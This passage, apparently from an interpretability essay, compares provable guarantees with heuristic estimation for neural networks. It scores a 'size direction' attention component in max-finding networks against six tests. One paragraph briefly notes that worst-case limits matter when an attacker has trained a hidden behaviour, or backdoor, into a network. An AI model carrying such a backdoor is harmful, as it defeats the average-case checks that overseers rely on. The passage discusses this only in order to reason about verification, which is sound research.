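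ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, concludes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. It proposes assuming there is no structure until someone points it out. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0, which nobody has proved. Interpretability researchers do too. When they say that one curve detector drives another, they assume no third neuron cancels the effect, without checking all the candidates. ARC applied this method to one of the networks that find the largest number, and its estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

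More recent work extends the approach to larger networks, but only untrained ones. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average loss of a wide MLP, a network made only of layers of neurons, without running it on examples. It finds this substantially more efficient than running the network on a random sample. The weights of these untrained networks are independent random numbers, so this is the most favourable case for assuming that nothing is coordinated. Training coordinates weights, and an estimate for a trained network has to account for the extent of that coordination.

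The choice between the two kinds of reasoning depends on whether someone might be causing the errors deliberately. Simon and colleagues note that the emerging theory of deep learning generally emphasises accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous limits on the worst case. That emphasis is sensible for forecasting a network's loss, but less so if an attacker is choosing the inputs or has trained a hidden behaviour into the network, because the attacker is then trying to make the errors add up rather than cancel.

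### The tests applied to one component

The networks that find the largest number contain an unusually clear candidate for a component. With 64 possible numbers, the attention scores form a 64-by-64 table showing how strongly each number in the list is attended to for each possible last number. Gross and colleagues split this table into a sum of simpler tables, ordered by size. The first is about 620 times as large as the second. Its values are almost the same for every last number and rise steadily with the number that receives attention, so they call it the "size direction".

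| Test | Result for the size direction |
|---|---|
| Predicts the effects of changing it, on a stated range | Faced in part: the proofs cover every input, but they vary the rest of the table, not the size direction |
| The rest is removable in any combination | Passes on at least 67.5% of inputs if we treat the rest as a whole; no useful guarantee if we simplify each table of weights separately |
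| Found again at the level claimed | Passes |
| Keeps its role on other tasks | Not faced: each network has only one task |
| Predicts a new edit | Not faced |
| Shorter description, errors included | Passes for the attention table, but not for the whole proof |

The result for the second test is better than it looks, because the comparable proof that uses the full table guarantees only 70.2%. Relying on the size direction therefore lowers the guarantee by less than three percentage points, and most of the shortfall comes from other parts of the proof. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of a number's position on attention, the average accuracy stayed at 99.9%, which is direct evidence that this effect is irrelevant, as supposed.

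The third test is easy here, because the calculation has no random starting point and the first table is so much larger than the others that it can't be confused with them. The same pattern also appeared in all 151 networks, which is evidence of universality, though the test doesn't require it.

On the sixth test, the component shortens the description of attention but does not yet reduce the computation needed to analyse the network. The full table has 4,096 entries, while the size direction needs 128 numbers and a limit on the error. But the proof that uses the size direction takes slightly more operations than the one that doesn't, because the copying step still requires a full calculation and bounding the error adds more operations.

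The missing edit would be simple. Reversing the sign of the size direction should make the network attend most to the smallest number and copy that instead. The description also predicts errors when the smallest number is below about 7, where copying is unreliable. With four random numbers, this happens in about 37% of inputs. If the edited network output the smallest number on nearly all the other inputs, the size direction would have passed the fifth test and most of the first. If it gave unrelated answers, the direction must be doing something that the description leaves out.
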